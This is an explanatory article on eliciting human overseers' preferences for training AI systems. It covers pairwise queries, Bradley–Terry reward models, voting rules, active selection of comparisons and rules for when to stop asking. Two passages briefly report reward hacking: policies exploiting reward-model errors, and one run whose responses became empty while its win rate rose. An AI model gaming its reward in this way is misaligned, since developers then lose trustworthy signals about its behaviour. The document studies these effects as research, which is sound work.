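# Eliciting preferences from human overseers with few pairwise questions, and knowing when to stop

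## What are overseers asked, and what does it mean for the outcome to be settled?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Economists and voting theorists have long studied it, and AI developers now depend on it. They ask people to judge a system's outputs, then train the system on those judgments. An overseer is a person whose judgments are used to train, evaluate or steer an AI system. The usual question is a pairwise query, in which the overseer sees two options and says which is better.

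Each answer takes an overseer's time, so whoever collects the answers must repeatedly decide which pair to show next and whether to show another at all. The second decision is harder to state clearly because it depends on what the answers are for and how sure the collector needs to be.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that has learned to imitate answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the next step with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, but that political positions change and the user should check a recent source.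 The user preferred GPT-4's reply.

That one choice doesn't show whether the user cared about the name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check. The developer gets only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on post-training shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Comparisons are appealing because judging is easier than writing, so a person who couldn't write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better.

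The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response a score. It is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

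If two responses have equal scores, the overseer has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scored response, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. In the South African case, this raises the Ramaphosa reply's score relative to the Zuma reply's. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal a response's absolute quality.

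Each choice is modelled as a probability because people do not always repeat their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. As a rough guide, if all the pairs were equally hard, there were no ties and the two sessions were independent, we would expect 68% agreement from people who pick their favoured response 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. The sample is small and the pairs surely differed in difficulty, but this is a lot of noise for a procedure that treats each answer as data about a stable preference.

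Lambert's deeper objection is that utility theory justifies giving each option a single score only when preferences obey certain axioms. He points out that people's preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no Bradley–Terry scores fit those preferences, but fitting the model will still produce scores.

The last step is to train the policy, which is the language model itself, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Training raises the average score that the reward model gives the policy's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the model the developer started with. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it training may produce responses that exploit the reward model's errors instead of better responses. Some newer methods, such as direct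 preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they still need the same answers from the same people.

### What the answers are meant to reveal

A developer might use overseers' answers to learn the whole reward function, the best option or policy for one person, or a group's choice under a voting rule.

The whole reward function is the most demanding of these. It covers every response to every prompt, including how much better one bad response is than another, even when no one would pick either. This matters because training pushes the policy towards responses that no overseer has compared, where the developer has only the reward model's scores to go on.

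Finding the best option for one person can take far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function. Suppose an overseer has sixteen drafts of an answer, and her judgments are consistent and free of noise. A knockout tournament finds the best draft in 15 comparisons, since each comparison eliminates one draft. Sorting all sixteen takes at least 45 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 16! possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Even the sorted list doesn't give the gaps between scores, which a reward function includes.

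The saving can be larger when the unknown is a single number. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, has the example of a practitioner who must choose a diagnostic classifier and has some private view of how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. The course materials treat that view as one angle. Show her two classifiers with known error rates, ask which she prefers, and her answer rules out part of the range of angles. Repeat this as a binary search, and the number of questions needed for precision ε grows as log(1/ε), against 1/ε² for general estimation in two dimensions. At ε = 0.01 that is about 7 against 10,000, ignoring constants. The comparison is a flattering one, since it relies on her caring about nothing except the two error rates. Where that holds, the angle also gives the best classification threshold for her, so nothing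 further needs asking. (How to pick good questions when the structure is less convenient is a subject in its own right.)

With a group, the number of queries needed depends largely on whether people agree. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, consider n people and m options, where each query asks one person to name her next favourite. Learning everyone's complete ranking takes n × m queries. But if everyone has the same favourite, n queries are enough to determine the winner under the Borda rule, defined below. For 100 people and 50 options, that is 100 queries instead of 5,000.

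Pairwise queries shrink this advantage. Finding one person's favourite among 50 options takes 49 comparisons, and sorting all 50 takes at least 215 in the worst case, so the ratio falls from 50 to a little over four. Agreement of this kind is also the easy case, since Shah and Yu note that most interesting voting rules require everyone's full ranking in the worst case.

### Which group choice?

A voting rule turns individual rankings into a collective choice. Three ideas will do for most purposes:

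- Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first.
- Borda gives an option one point for every other option that a person ranks below it, adds the points over all people, and picks the highest total.
- A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time. There may be none. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

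These can disagree about the same people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B wins under plurality, with 9 first places against 8 for A and 6 for C. C wins under Borda, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. There is no Condorcet winner, since people prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

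All 69 pairwise answers from the 23 people are in, but they don't yet settle what the group wants, and asking the same people more questions would not help. The collector has to choose a voting rule before anyone can tell whether the answers are sufficient. Developers ordinarily skip this step in RLHF. Conitzer and colleagues argue that fitting one reward model to many people's answers already combines their preferences, but in an opaque or flawed way, and the pooled scores can hide disagreement.

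### Four senses of "settled"

Suppose the rule is Borda and 22 of the 23 people have answered every question. The missing person is one of the two in the bottom row, but the collector does not know that. B and C have 23 points each, and A has 20. Whether the collector can stop depends on which of four standards applies.

**The answer is certain.** The collector stops when no missing answer can change the result. Here, the last person's answers still can. A cannot win, since a first place from her would bring it only to 22, but B and C are tied and she will rank one above the other. Asking her "B or C?" settles the result. Her views on A cannot affect who wins, so she doesn't need to answer the other two questions. Theorists use the term "necessary winner" for an option that wins whatever the missing answers are.

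This is the strictest standard and also the least robust, because it treats each recorded answer as final. If people would reverse some of their choices three days later, the result is certain only given their first answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has some chance of going the other way, so no finite number of answers makes it certain which of two options has the higher score.

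**The answer is statistically supported.** The collector stops when the chance of announcing a wrong result is below a stated level, such as 5%. If the last person is equally likely to favour B or C, naming C now would be wrong half the time, so the collector must go on. If there were good evidence that 98% of people like her prefer C to B, naming C would carry a 2% risk, and the collector could stop without asking her. The same standard applies when all the answers are in but are noisy. In both cases, the accuracy of the stated risk depends on the probability model behind it. The risk must also be adjusted for repeated checking, because a collector who checks after every answer has many chances to stop at a misleading moment.

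**The answer is good enough.** A collector may not need to know the winner if the contenders are close. Suppose she picks C now. In the worst case, the last person ranks B first and C last, leaving B with 25 points and C with 23. The largest possible loss is therefore 2 points, where the highest possible total is 46. If she decided beforehand to accept a loss of 2, she can stop, even though she still does not know whether B or C would have won. This standard requires a meaningful measure of loss. A loss of two Borda points is easy to compute, but it is not obvious how much worse off it leaves anybody.

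**The next answer is worth less than the time it takes.** The last standard weighs the expected benefit of asking against the person's time. Say that all six possible rankings are equally likely for the last person. If the collector picks C without asking, she loses nothing in the three cases where C is above B, one point in two of the others, and two points in the remaining one. The average loss is two-thirds of a Borda point, and asking "B or C?" would remove it. So the question is worth asking if the time it takes is worth less than two-thirds of a point. This standard is the most economical but needs the most inputs, because the collector must have probabilities for the answers and an exchange rate between Borda points and minutes of a person's time.

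### How collection ends in practice

Several papers use human judgments collected in uniform counts, which suggest that the researchers chose the numbers beforehand rather than using the answers to decide when to stop. For *PAWS* (2026), a paper on robot learning, ten people each compared 50 pairs of video clips on each of two simulated tasks, giving 500 comparisons per task. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for every comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 31,250 human annotations, with 25 ratings per response in the part where people rated responses one at a time.

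Three recent reports from developers give less detail about how much human preference data to collect. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, used RLHF data from an earlier NVIDIA model. That data combined two existing sets of human preferences with synthetic safety data, so this stage involved no new collection to stop. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on later NVIDIA models, outlines the larger model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and distillation from specialised teacher models. The outline includes neither a budget for human comparisons nor a stopping rule. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, with the language model itself, which evaluates responses using written rubrics. DeepSeek claims superior performance from "only a minimal set of diverse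 human annotations", but does not give the number of annotations there or explain how it decided that the set was large enough.

Three reports are too few to characterise an industry, and a team may well have a rule that it does not publish. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern post-training. In the typical contract he sketches, a buyer pays a vendor about $500,000 for data delivered in several batches, and throws out much of the first batches while working out what to ask for. Presumably such a collection ends when the vendor has delivered what the buyer paid for.

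A budget of this sort keeps costs predictable, but it is not a stopping rule in the sense used here, because the number of answers does not depend on what the answers are. If a pair has a quota of 25 votes and the first 13 all favor the same response, the other 12 cannot change the majority. Those 12 votes are wasted if the target is only which response the majority prefers, but they help a developer who is fitting a reward model and also wants to know how large the majority is. With a quota of four, the votes may split two to two, and collection then ends when another answer would have been most useful.

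## Which comparison should be asked next, and how many answers does choosing well save?

A fixed quota wastes answers when the votes are lopsided, and a badly chosen pair wastes them too. If earlier answers already imply that an overseer will prefer the Ramaphosa reply to the Zuma reply, asking her will barely change the reward model. Active learning methods use the answers so far to choose the next question, whereas drawing pairs at random takes almost no computation. Some researchers who compared the two found that active learning gave equally good results with a sixth of the data, while others found no dependable gain.

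### How the main rules work

The oldest rule in RLHF for choosing comparisons comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017). A developer trains several reward models on the same answers, so the models differ only by chance in training. Each model predicts the answer for every candidate pair, and people judge the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call this a crude approximation to choosing by information gain. They add that Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Models with the same architecture and data can also share a mistake, and the rule gives low priority to pairs on which they agree but are wrong.

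Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the developer's uncertainty about which reward model is right. Let p be a model's predicted probability that the overseer prefers A, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a two-way choice. Then

expected gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

Suppose two equally credible models predict a 10% and a 90% chance that the overseer will prefer the first option. The average is 50%, so the developer has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing which model was right would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The other 0.53 bits are the information the developer can expect to gain about which model is right by asking the question. Now suppose both models predict 50%. The answer is just as hard to guess, but the expected gain is zero because neither answer would favour one model over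 the other.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses a stand-in that takes less compute, p(1−p), where p is a single predicted probability. It equals 0.25 in both of these cases. Because it drops the second term of the formula, it can choose questions about pairs already known to be close ties.

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, describes each pair by a vector z, the features of one response minus the features of the other, and assumes that the score difference is z·θ for some unknown list of weights θ. After any set of answers, the plausible values of θ fill an ellipsoid. Its volume falls as the determinant of the matrix Σ p(1−p) z zᵀ rises, so the next pair should be the one that raises the determinant most. Suppose overseers have judged 100 pairs that differ only in length and 4 that differ only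 in politeness. If p(1−p) is the same throughout, the determinant is proportional to 100 × 4 = 400. One more question about length would raise this to 404, while one about politeness would raise it to 500. The related G-optimal design is meant to shrink the widest confidence interval for any pair's score difference.

A developer may care less about the whole score function than about the responses the trained policy might give. Cercola and colleagues use Thompson sampling to focus their questions on those responses. Their reward model has a probability distribution over the weights in its last layer instead of fixed values. They draw a set of weights at random from this distribution, and the response that scores highest under those weights becomes the first of the pair. A response with a middling but very uncertain score will sometimes be chosen, which keeps the method from settling too early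 on one response. The second response is either another strong one or the one whose comparison with the first is hardest to predict, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets the mix.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a response that looks good with one that looks bad. Its double reversed Thompson sampling method draws scores twice and pairs the best response from one draw with the worst from the other. Its DeltaUCB method picks the pair with the largest quality gap that the confidence intervals allow. Both are based on the hypothesis that training depends more on the difference in quality between two responses than on how good either one is. These comparisons often have low information gain because the answer is easy to guess, but the methods choose them to provide clear training examples rather than to find out what people want.

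### Three pairs, three choices

The rules can disagree even in a very small problem. Suppose a developer has these estimates for three pairs, where a positive score difference means that people prefer the left-hand response:

| Pair | Estimated score difference | Confidence interval | Half-width minus distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 | 0.6 |
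| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

A developer who follows G-optimal design will ask about pair 1, which has the widest interval, while one who uses the p(1−p) shortcut will ask about pair 3, whose answer is the least predictable.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, would ask about pair 2. They want a reward model that gets the direction of every preference right. The direction of pair 1 is already settled, because its whole interval lies above zero. Pair 3 is undecided, but its interval needs to shrink by only 0.2 to exclude zero. Pair 2 has the most remaining uncertainty, which is their term for the quantity in the last column, and their simpler algorithm always asks about the pair where it is largest.

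The right choice depends on what the answers are for. Someone who needs the whole reward function has good reason to ask about pair 1, since its interval runs from a clear majority for the left-hand response to near-unanimity. DeltaUCB also selects pair 1, but for the unrelated reason that the pair's gap might be as large as 5.

### Why classical designs fit badly, and what the guarantee needs

Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimal design use only the widths of the intervals, not their locations. They illustrate the problem with an artificial case of d pairs whose features are unrelated, so an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. All the score differences are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The widest-interval rule spreads questions almost evenly, so every pair receives roughly as many answers as the hardest one needs, and the total is of the order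 of d/ε². Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the developer drops each easy pair once its direction is clear, and the total is about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example favours their rule, because real pairs share features, so evenly spread questions would also help with the hard pair.

Their main guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm, which begins with a warm-up sample from a G-optimal design. In each later round, the developer computes which questions would best narrow the intervals of the unsettled pairs, collects the answers, and drops every pair whose estimate is far enough from zero. The required distance halves each round. When no pairs are left, the developer asks the questions from these rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, that model gives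 the correct direction for every pair in the pool.

The leading term in the number of answers is

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the questions, of the largest ratio (variance of a pair's estimated score difference) / (its true score difference)²

Logarithmic factors multiply this term, and the warm-up and the requirements of the confidence bounds add further terms. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, whereas ρ* is small when the pool at hand is easy. The result rests on several conditions:

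- Score differences must really be a linear function of the features, with a known formula turning them into probabilities.
- No pair may be an exact tie. As the smallest difference shrinks towards zero, the bound grows without limit, and halving the difference can quadruple ρ*.
- The developer must know in advance how lopsided the answers to the most lopsided pair could be, because the length of the warm-up depends on it.
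- The confidence bound is valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on earlier answers. This is why the algorithm ends with a second collection, which doubles the cost of the main rounds.

Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can do much better on the leading term. ρ* is at most 2.8 times their lower-bound quantity for score differences of up to 3, and at most about 19 times for differences of up to 5.

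Most of the questions go to near-ties, where mistakes matter least because a policy that gives the worse of two almost equal responses loses almost nothing. Getting the direction of every preference right is a demanding target, and Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

### What the experiments found

The sharpest challenge to active selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Their set-up differs from the others in almost every respect:

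| Study | What the researchers trained | Baseline | Budget | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Scores for 100 simulated items | Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit | 500 to 20,000 comparisons | A probability formula |
| Cercola and colleagues | A reward model built on Pythia-70M | Two responses drawn at random | 1,400 and 3,500 comparisons | PairRM, a reward model |
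| Zhao and Jun | A linear reward model on features from Gemma 2 2B | Random pairs and four other rules | Batches of 50 | Human choices recorded earlier |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B, and a reward model built on it | Random pairs and other rules | Up to about 60,000 pairs | Qwen 3 235B as judge |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Random pairs | 10,000 examples, 625 training steps | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |

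In none of the five did a person answer a question that a selection rule had just chosen.

The largest claimed saving, 86%, comes from a simulation in which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos gave each of 100 items a hidden score and generated answers from the differences. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, runs in rounds like a chess tournament. The first round pairs items at random, and each later round matches items with the highest p(1−p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the method's budget at around 550.) A hundred items form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so random pairing needed the equivalent of every pair more than three times over. The simulation also has no prompts, text or features, so comparing two items gives no information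 about similar ones. Reward models are meant to make that kind of inference, so the 86% can't be carried over to them.

Cercola and colleagues did use a language model, though a tiny one. After 1,400 comparisons, reward models trained on randomly drawn pairs predicted 56.1% of PairRM's choices on new prompts, and the best setting of their active method reached 59.7%. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. With 3,500 comparisons, the gap was wider, at 54.9% and 63.5%, but that was a single run, and the baseline did worse than it had with less data. Encouragingly, every active setting beat random selection at both budgets, but none of these reward models was good, since guessing would score 50%.

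Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on real preferences by replaying choices that people had made in Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless responses. It gave the most accurate reward models over 50 random splits of the data. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while asking about the most nearly tied pairs started slowly and caught up. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses. As judged by two independent reward models, their method did better than all five baselines, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The replay can't show how consistently people would answer the same question, because each pair has one fixed label.

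The figure of one-sixth comes from Melikidze and colleagues. They generated responses to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule then chose two responses to each prompt for the AI judge to compare. They trained Tulu 3 8B on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) and tested it on four benchmarks. Training on random pairs raised its mean score from 0.506 by 0.046, compared with 0.127 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.120 for DeltaUCB. With either of the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs did better than 60,000 random ones. More than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's advantage over random pairs comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses.

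Older active rules did worse than random selection in the same experiment. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome added only 0.016, and ordinary double Thompson sampling, which tends to pair two strong responses, added 0.023. The largest gain for DPO on these common tasks, 0.137, came from a baseline that asks a judge no questions. For every prompt, it pairs a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and labels the larger model's response as better.

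That trick fails for reward models, where the automatic pairs improved the benchmark score by 0.100, against 0.278 for random pairs. Active selection also saved fewer answers here, since the reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the result from the full dataset. DeltaUCB improved the score by 0.339 in the main comparison but by an average of only 0.282 over five repeat runs, close to the 0.278 for random pairs. The repeats may have used other settings, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned their rules separately for reward models and DPO. Even so, the gain for reward models looks far less reliable than the gain for DPO, which held up in the repeats at 0.101.

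Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, in which the model in training writes both responses itself, so the candidates change as it learns. Their active rule keeps the prompts where the model is most uncertain what to write, then picks the pairs with the largest score gap according to the model's own probabilities. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on selected pairs. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the rates for random and selected pairs were 60.9% and 61.5%, respectively, with a strong reward model as judge, and 85.1% and 66.4% with GPT-5-mini. A cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it.

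Active selection prevented some collapses, but not reliably. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness against a safety reward model, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with enormous variation between runs, while active selection left them roughly unchanged. In one collapse they traced with the same model and judge, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, although the win rate had risen above 70%. With Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and a weak judge, however, scores fell by an average of 9.4 points under active selection and rose by 1.1 under random selection.

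### What might reconcile them

Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models need only slight steering, so almost any pair will do. This can't be the whole explanation, because selection nearly tripled the improvement of Tulu 3 8B, which is also a strong pretrained model and a little larger than any of theirs.

The origin of the responses probably matters more. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very unequal ability, so a random pair often had much less contrast than the pool could offer. In online DPO, all the candidates come from one model at one point in training, and even the widest gap among them may be small. Oh and colleagues also cite this, arguing that such candidates are already so informative that random choice is hard to improve on. Both groups looked for large gaps, so the difference in their results is less likely to come from the selection rule. Neither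 group tested this directly by applying one rule to both kinds of candidates.

The two groups also predicted the gaps differently. Oh and colleagues used the scores implied by the model in training. Melikidze and colleagues built their predictor on an existing reward model, which had already learned from a large body of preference data, and the saving of five-sixths does not count that data. A team collecting judgments in a new specialist field, where answers are most expensive, would have no such predictor to start from.

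The studies also measured success differently. Oh and colleagues measured win rates with the same judge that had supplied the training labels, and they show that a weak judge can give win rates above 90% to models whose general abilities have collapsed. The other studies measured reward-model accuracy, benchmark scores or the correlation with simulated scores. The choice of measure matters, because Melikidze and colleagues found that the pairs that were best for DPO were the worst for a reward model.

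The implications for human overseers are uncertain. The AI judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, and an AI judge may have biases that active selection makes worse. People are also inconsistent, which should do the most harm when a rule selects near-ties, where answers are closest to random, and the least when it selects large gaps. The extra computing time that Oh and colleagues object to would matter much less with human overseers. An extra 172 seconds of processing is long for a label from a reward model, but not for one from a doctor who needs ten minutes to give it, provided that the selection actually saves labels.

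### No rule for the last question

If further answers bring the last column of the table to −1.0, −0.3 and −0.1 for the three pairs, every direction is settled at the chosen level of confidence. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule still selects the pair with the largest value, so the overseer gets another question about pair 3. Any selection rule would also produce another question, because it ranks the available questions and one always ranks first.

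The greedy algorithm takes a labelling budget as an input and runs until the budget is spent. A separate lemma gives a condition that could end it sooner, which is that every interval excludes zero. This condition works only if the intervals are valid, and the paper's intervals assume that earlier answers did not influence which questions were asked. Active selection violates that assumption because it uses earlier answers to choose the next question. If one pair is an exact tie, its interval should continue to include zero however many answers are collected, so the condition may never hold.

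The other experiments ended for reasons unrelated to the answers. Melikidze and colleagues stopped when they had used every prompt, and Oh and colleagues stopped after 625 training steps. Swiss InfoGain comes closest to having a stopping point, because Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos intend it to continue until no informative pairs remain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, p(1−p) is never exactly zero, so somebody has to set a threshold below which the gain is too small to justify an overseer's time. That threshold is a stopping rule, and the pairing method does not determine where to set it.

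## When is one more question to one person no longer worth asking?

One stopping rule is to measure each question's expected information and the burden of asking it in the same units, and to stop when the burden is greater for every available question. Robotics researchers proposed this rule in 2019 and overstated its merits by calling it optimal. It can fail when someone's preferences look ordinary but might not be.

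### Subtracting the cost from the information

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) is about robots learning how their users want them to move. The robot shows a user two short trajectories, and the user picks the better one. A trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and only the user knows the weights, ω. The robot keeps a probability distribution over ω and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer.

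The stopping rule uses the quantity

r* = the largest value, over all available questions Q, of I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q)

Here I is the expected information gain from the previous section, in bits, q is the answer, and c(Q) is the cost of the question. If r* is zero or more, the robot asks the question with the largest value. If r* is negative, it stops asking. The cost can vary between questions, and it can rise as the user sees more questions of the same kind. But it has to be in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert a minute of somebody's time into bits.

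The proof considers any longer series of questions that could be asked when r* is negative. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a later question should add no more information than it would if asked now. No question asked now has a net value above r*, so a series of five has a net value of at most five times r*, which is also negative. Conversely, if r* is zero or more, asking the best question and then stopping is at least as good as stopping at once.

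Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users in four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. To set the cost of a question, they first simulated 100 users with random weights. For each user, they found the cost that would have ended the questions once the estimate of ω stopped improving, then averaged these costs. With that average, the questions to 100 new simulated users ended near the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This held both for a flat cost per question and for a cost that was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature.

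This shows that a cost tuned on some users works for others drawn from the same distribution, but it does not test a cost based on anyone's time. The paper also reports a study with real people, 15 in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, but each sequence was fixed at 30 questions, so the study did not test the stopping rule.

### What "optimal" assumes

A small example shows the gap in the proof. Suppose there are five hypotheses about what an overseer wants. One has probability 0.99, and the other four split the remaining 0.01 equally. Answers are noiseless, any yes/no question is available, and each question carries a penalty of 0.09 bits. The most informative question is whether the likely hypothesis is true, which yields 0.081 bits. This is less than the penalty, so r* is negative and the rule is to stop.

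But if the answer is a surprising "no", four equally likely hypotheses remain, and two more questions will identify the right one. Each of those yields a full bit for 0.09. The collector's options compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected information (bits) | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the first question only | 0.081 | 0.090 | −0.009 |
| Ask all three questions whatever the answers | 0.101 | 0.270 | −0.169 |
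| Ask the first, and the other two only after a "no" | 0.101 | 0.092 | +0.009 |

The last plan is the best, but the proof does not cover it. The step about overlapping answers is correct when the list of questions is fixed in advance, so that the collector asks the follow-up questions even when they are pointless. An adaptive collector asks them only after a surprising answer, which happens 1% of the time. Her next question is then worth about twelve times as much as any question was at the start.

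The first question plus a single follow-up still has a net value of −0.0001 bits, so the collector has to look ahead to all three questions. The net value of the adaptive plan also grows with the number of unlikely hypotheses. If 1,024 of them share the 0.01 probability, the plan requires ten follow-up questions after a "no", and its net value rises from 0.009 to 0.082 bits.

For a developer, the likely hypothesis might be that an overseer has the usual preferences, and the others might be the ways she could be unusual. The rule then skips the one question that would reveal an unusual overseer. Because the second half of the proof is sound, the rule can stop the questions too early but, by its own measure, never too late.

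The same group came close to this point a year later. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) say that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, the stronger property that matters when earlier answers determine later questions. They accept that choosing one question at a time by information gain therefore has no theoretical guarantee, although the 2019 paper had claimed one. They still keep the stopping theorem, but the five-hypothesis case contradicts it as stated. A full repair would take a lot of computation, because finding the best adaptive sequence of questions is, as they note, NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

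### Information that would change the decision

Even an exact calculation of information minus cost can send a collector wrong, because a bit about someone's reward function has no fixed value. Decision theorists use a different quantity, the value of information:

value of a question = expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer − value of the best choice now

Suppose a household robot can carry plates by a fast route or a slow one. For 99% of users, the fast route is worth 1 unit more than the slow one. The other 1% have a toddler in the house, and for them the fast route is 50 units worse. Without asking, the robot does better to take the fast route, which has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 relative to the slow one. If it first asks about toddlers, it can take the slow route in the homes that have one, which raises the expected value to 0.99. The question is therefore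 worth 0.50 units, although it yields only 0.081 bits. Asking whether the user likes plates stacked by size or by colour could yield a full bit, but the answer has no value if the robot can't stack plates.

The two-thirds of a Borda point in the 23-voter example was a value of this kind. Such a value is the right quantity to use when the collector knows which options are available. Information about the whole reward function is a more sensible measure when she doesn't yet know what the answers will be used for, as is partly the case in RLHF.

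A collector who looks only one question ahead can go wrong with this measure too. Suppose an overseer is 90% likely to prefer A to B, and each of her answers is correct 80% of the time. One answer in favour of B would lower the odds on A from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1. The collector would still choose A, so a single question has no value. A second answer for B would lower the odds to 0.56 to 1 and change the choice to B, but a collector who looks only one question ahead would stop before asking either question.

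### Testing the leader against its rivals

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, designed a procedure called ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons) for someone who needs only the best option. The person says which of two options is better, as in an ordinary pairwise query, and also how many times better it is.

Each option has a true priority, a positive number. The model assumes that the logarithm of a stated ratio equals the logarithm of the true ratio plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A typical error multiplies or divides the ratio by about 1.16 at σ = 0.15 and by about 1.65 at σ = 0.5.

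ALEC begins with enough comparisons to link all the options, directly or through others. After each answer, the software re-estimates the priorities by least squares and re-ranks the options. The next question compares the leader with the highest-ranked option that the person has not yet compared with it directly. If the leader has already been compared with every other option, the procedure moves on to the second-ranked option, and it never repeats a pair. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that comparing two options directly reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them more than any other single question. If two options are linked only through a third, the variance of the estimated gap is 2σ², and asking about the pair directly lowers it to two-thirds of σ².

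Before the questions start, the person states how large a loss is acceptable, for example a choice whose priority is up to 5% below the best. Let x be the estimated log-priorities, ℓ the current leader, s the estimated noise and R the factor that multiplies σ² in the variance of a gap (2 and then two-thirds in the example above). Then

probability that the loss exceeds 5% ≤ the sum, over all rivals j, of F( −(x_ℓ − x_j + 0.051) / (s √R_ℓj) )

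F is the cumulative Student-t distribution, and 0.051 is −ln(0.95), the 5% tolerance on the log scale. Each term is the posterior probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than a given rival. Adding the terms overstates the risk, since several rivals may be better at once. Questioning ends when the sum is 10% or less, or after 2n further questions for n options.

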